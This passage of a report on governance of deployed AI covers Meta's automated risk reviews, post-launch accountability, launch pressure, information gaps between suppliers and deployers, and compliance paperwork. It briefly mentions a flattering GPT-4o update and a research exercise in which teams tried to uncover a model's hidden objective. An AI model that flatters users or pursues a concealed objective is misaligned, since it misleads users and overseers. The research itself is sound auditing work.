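The workshops did not settle how often to repeat reviews of deployed systems, or whether to base the timing on set dates or on events. When NIST (2026) released the findings in March, it still listed how often to monitor systems and how to balance automated and human checks as open questions.

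### Meta's automated risk reviews

Meta has dealt with the speed problem by automating much of its launch review. Current and former employees say the company has had to review products for privacy risks since a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission. Until recently, staff conducted nearly all of these reviews, and an update could not reach users until risk assessors approved it.

*Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, describes internal Meta documents that set out a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments. A product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an "instant decision", which lists the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team verifies that it has met those requirements before launching.

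Meta disputed the report. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta". He confirmed that Meta uses the questionnaire and the instant decision, but said the company was automating rules that people had written, such as when a new product must delete data.

| Question | Allyn and Bond's report | Meta's reply |
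|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | An AI-driven system, in most cases | People, who write the rules and control the process |
| Which projects? | Up to 90%, possibly including AI safety and risks to young people | Low-risk decisions only |
| When do people review a project? | When it involves new risks or the product team asks | When the system flags an issue or has no rule for it |
| Who checks the result? | The product team confirms that it met the requirements | Meta audits automated decisions |

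The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If people write a general rule and software applies it to a project, people have set the policy, but nobody has judged whether it suits that project. The term "low-risk" causes a similar difficulty. Fortune (2025) quotes Meta as saying it relies on technology for low-risk decisions and on people for novel or complex ones. Sherman named youth protection and AI governance among the first areas for the new process. Many decisions in those areas may well be minor, but someone or something has to recognise the exceptions. Laws that rely on words like "substantial" have the same weakness.

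The questionnaire is another weak point, because a team will not report a risk it has not noticed. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company does not primarily evaluate them on privacy. He said that some earlier self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises" and missed significant risks. Krieger left before the new process began, so his account is better evidence about the incentives than about how well the software works.

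Writing for EPIC, a US privacy group, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) object more broadly in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, arguing that AI is unsuited to assessing risks and that Meta is putting profit before safety. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years on public policy at Facebook, was more sympathetic. She told Allyn and Bond that automated flagging could help people with limited time by reducing duplicated work, but that people still needed to check the system.

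Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk team in October 2025, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which relays a New York Times report. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for products, told staff that automation had made compliance "more accurate and reliable".

According to *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, March 2026), Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. In most of them, AI does a first pass, while experts check its accuracy and concentrate on new or serious problems. The software also scans product proposals and checks for problems as engineers write code, so it could catch a risk that a team left out of its answers. Meta now intends manual work to be the fallback.

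Protti publishes no error rates, although Meta should be able to estimate them from its audits. Suppose Meta automates 27,000 reviews a year, and experts recheck 300 at random and find six serious mistakes. The estimated error rate would be 2%, or 540 serious mistakes a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 250 to 1,160. To show that the software is more accurate than people, Meta would also have to give both the same projects to review and score their decisions the same way.

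Later, in spring 2026, attackers took over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts through an AI support tool that sent password reset links without checking who owned the email address. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that about six weeks passed between the first attacks and their discovery, but it does not link the fault to the automated reviews. Human reviewers might also have missed the fault, so the breach does not settle the question either.

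### Ownership after approval

Someone has to approve a system before it launches, so the organisation usually knows who makes that decision. The NIST participants were much less sure who is responsible after launch. They asked who should monitor the system, who must repair the damage after an incident, and who has the power to act on a finding.

Evidence from outside the workshops also supports this. In the federal survey, some hospitals said they did not know whether anyone was checking their models. Like the workshop accounts, these answers are self-reported, but the hospitals had little reason to exaggerate their ignorance. The financial chatbot is a documented case, in which the company kept rebuilding the chatbot's library without a reassessment.

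US device rules give manufacturers continuing duties, and the EU AI Act will do the same for suppliers of high-risk systems. But a supplier may never learn that a hospital has started using its AI scribe in a stroke unit, and the hospital may never learn that the supplier has changed the model. Each could do its own part properly while nobody checked how the new model handles stroke patients. A hospital could make one person responsible for how the current model performs wherever the hospital uses it, but this would achieve little unless that person could get information from the supplier and suspend the tool.

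### Pressure to launch

Practitioners also say that reviewers answer to people who want the product to launch. Allyn and Bond report that Meta evaluates product teams partly on how quickly they release products, and that under the new process those teams decide whether to ask for a manual review. EMARKETER, citing The Information, reports that Meta's privacy teams might lose their authority to delay launches. An anonymous former executive told Allyn and Bond that faster launches with less opposition would mean higher risks.

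The NIST participants described a wish to "move fast and break things" even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. They also said that suppliers will not build monitoring features unless customers pay for them. Competition would therefore affect even a company with fully independent reviewers, because a rival could leave out the monitoring and sell the same product for less.

In the interviews by Kallina and colleagues and by Groves and colleagues, some interviewees recalled that their organisations had dismissed risks or unwelcome answers. But an employee who lost an argument may describe the manager's reasons less generously than the manager would.

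The claim that these reporting lines cause harm rests largely on testimony. Meta's documents show who makes a decision, but not whether worse products resulted. OpenAI admitted that it launched its flattering GPT-4o update despite testers' doubts, and a company has little reason to invent such a mistake. But good test results and favourable user ratings also influenced that decision, and they might have persuaded an independent reviewer to approve the launch too.

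Comparing companies whose reviewers can block a launch with those whose reviewers can only advise would be more informative. The comparison would have to include both the harms reviewers prevented and the sound updates they delayed. A reviewer who gains nothing from a launch may be too cautious and may know less about the product than the people who built it.

### Evidence held by other companies

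The complaint with the most support outside the workshops is that one company holds the evidence another needs. Rao and colleagues cite work showing that developers don't know how people use their models unless the businesses deploying the models monitor that use and pass the information on. One participant described the opposite problem, that organisations could not see what outside applications would do with their data.

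Microsoft sends its retirement notices to the scribe company and not to the hospital, which confirms part of this. Some experimental evidence comes from an exercise, described by Rao and colleagues, in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the one team without that access failed. That team had the same kind of access as an ordinary customer, though a single team's result cannot show how large the disadvantage usually is.

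Companies withhold information both to serve their own interests and to meet obligations to others. Participants mentioned trade secrets and a lack of incentives to report incidents, and one of the papers cites the legal risks of disclosure. Activity logs can also contain personal data that a supplier may not share without consent, and the supplier may have promised business customers not to share the logs. A hospital could avoid some of these conflicts by asking for version numbers, test results and dates of changes instead of other customers' conversations.

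An organisation can also lack evidence of how its staff use AI. Participants pointed out that employees may use AI services on personal accounts or devices, even when their employer provides an approved tool. The benefits office might monitor its official system perfectly and still not know that staff had pasted claimants' details into another.

### Paperwork and findings

The NIST participants mentioned two ideas that help explain how an organisation can complete its documents without discovering much. The first is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. The second is the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data are easy to find. For example, a benefits office can easily count how many of its systems have an up-to-date impact assessment. If it judges managers by that number, they will produce assessments whether or not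 these reveal any harms.

Official rules can create similar incentives by rewarding paperwork, as Canada's credit for consultation can, or by attaching negative consequences to findings, as New York's bias audits can. The evidence on how staff respond comes mainly from testimony such as Krieger's. One NIST participant asked why anyone should trust companies to monitor their own compliance when there were so many compliance failures.

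Rewarding reviewers for the number of problems they find would not solve this, because they could record trivial faults. The office could have someone independent recheck a sample of assessments for serious problems that the reviewers missed. That would cost more than counting files, and managers would need some assurance that an honest admission would not count against them.

### Procedure as a cause of delay

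More procedure can also make monitoring worse. One NIST participant called compliance "incredibly burdensome" and said that organisations could take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the usual rules on research with human subjects. Hiring someone to do the work could also take months. Protti similarly complains that experts at Meta often spent hours gathering information and filling in standard forms before a launch review could begin.

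Both accounts come from people the procedures constrained, and neither gives an average approval time. But even a moderate delay matters when a system changes often. If a system changes five times a year at random times, and a study takes three months to approve, there is a 71% chance that it will change at least once before the study starts. The researchers may then have to rewrite their plan or measure a different version from the one they described.

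Abolishing the approval step would remove a protection for the patients or claimants whose records researchers want to read. A hospital could instead approve a monitoring method once, with limits on which records staff may see and how long they may keep them, and let staff repeat it after each update. Staff would need new approval only to go beyond those limits, for example to keep recordings of consultations.
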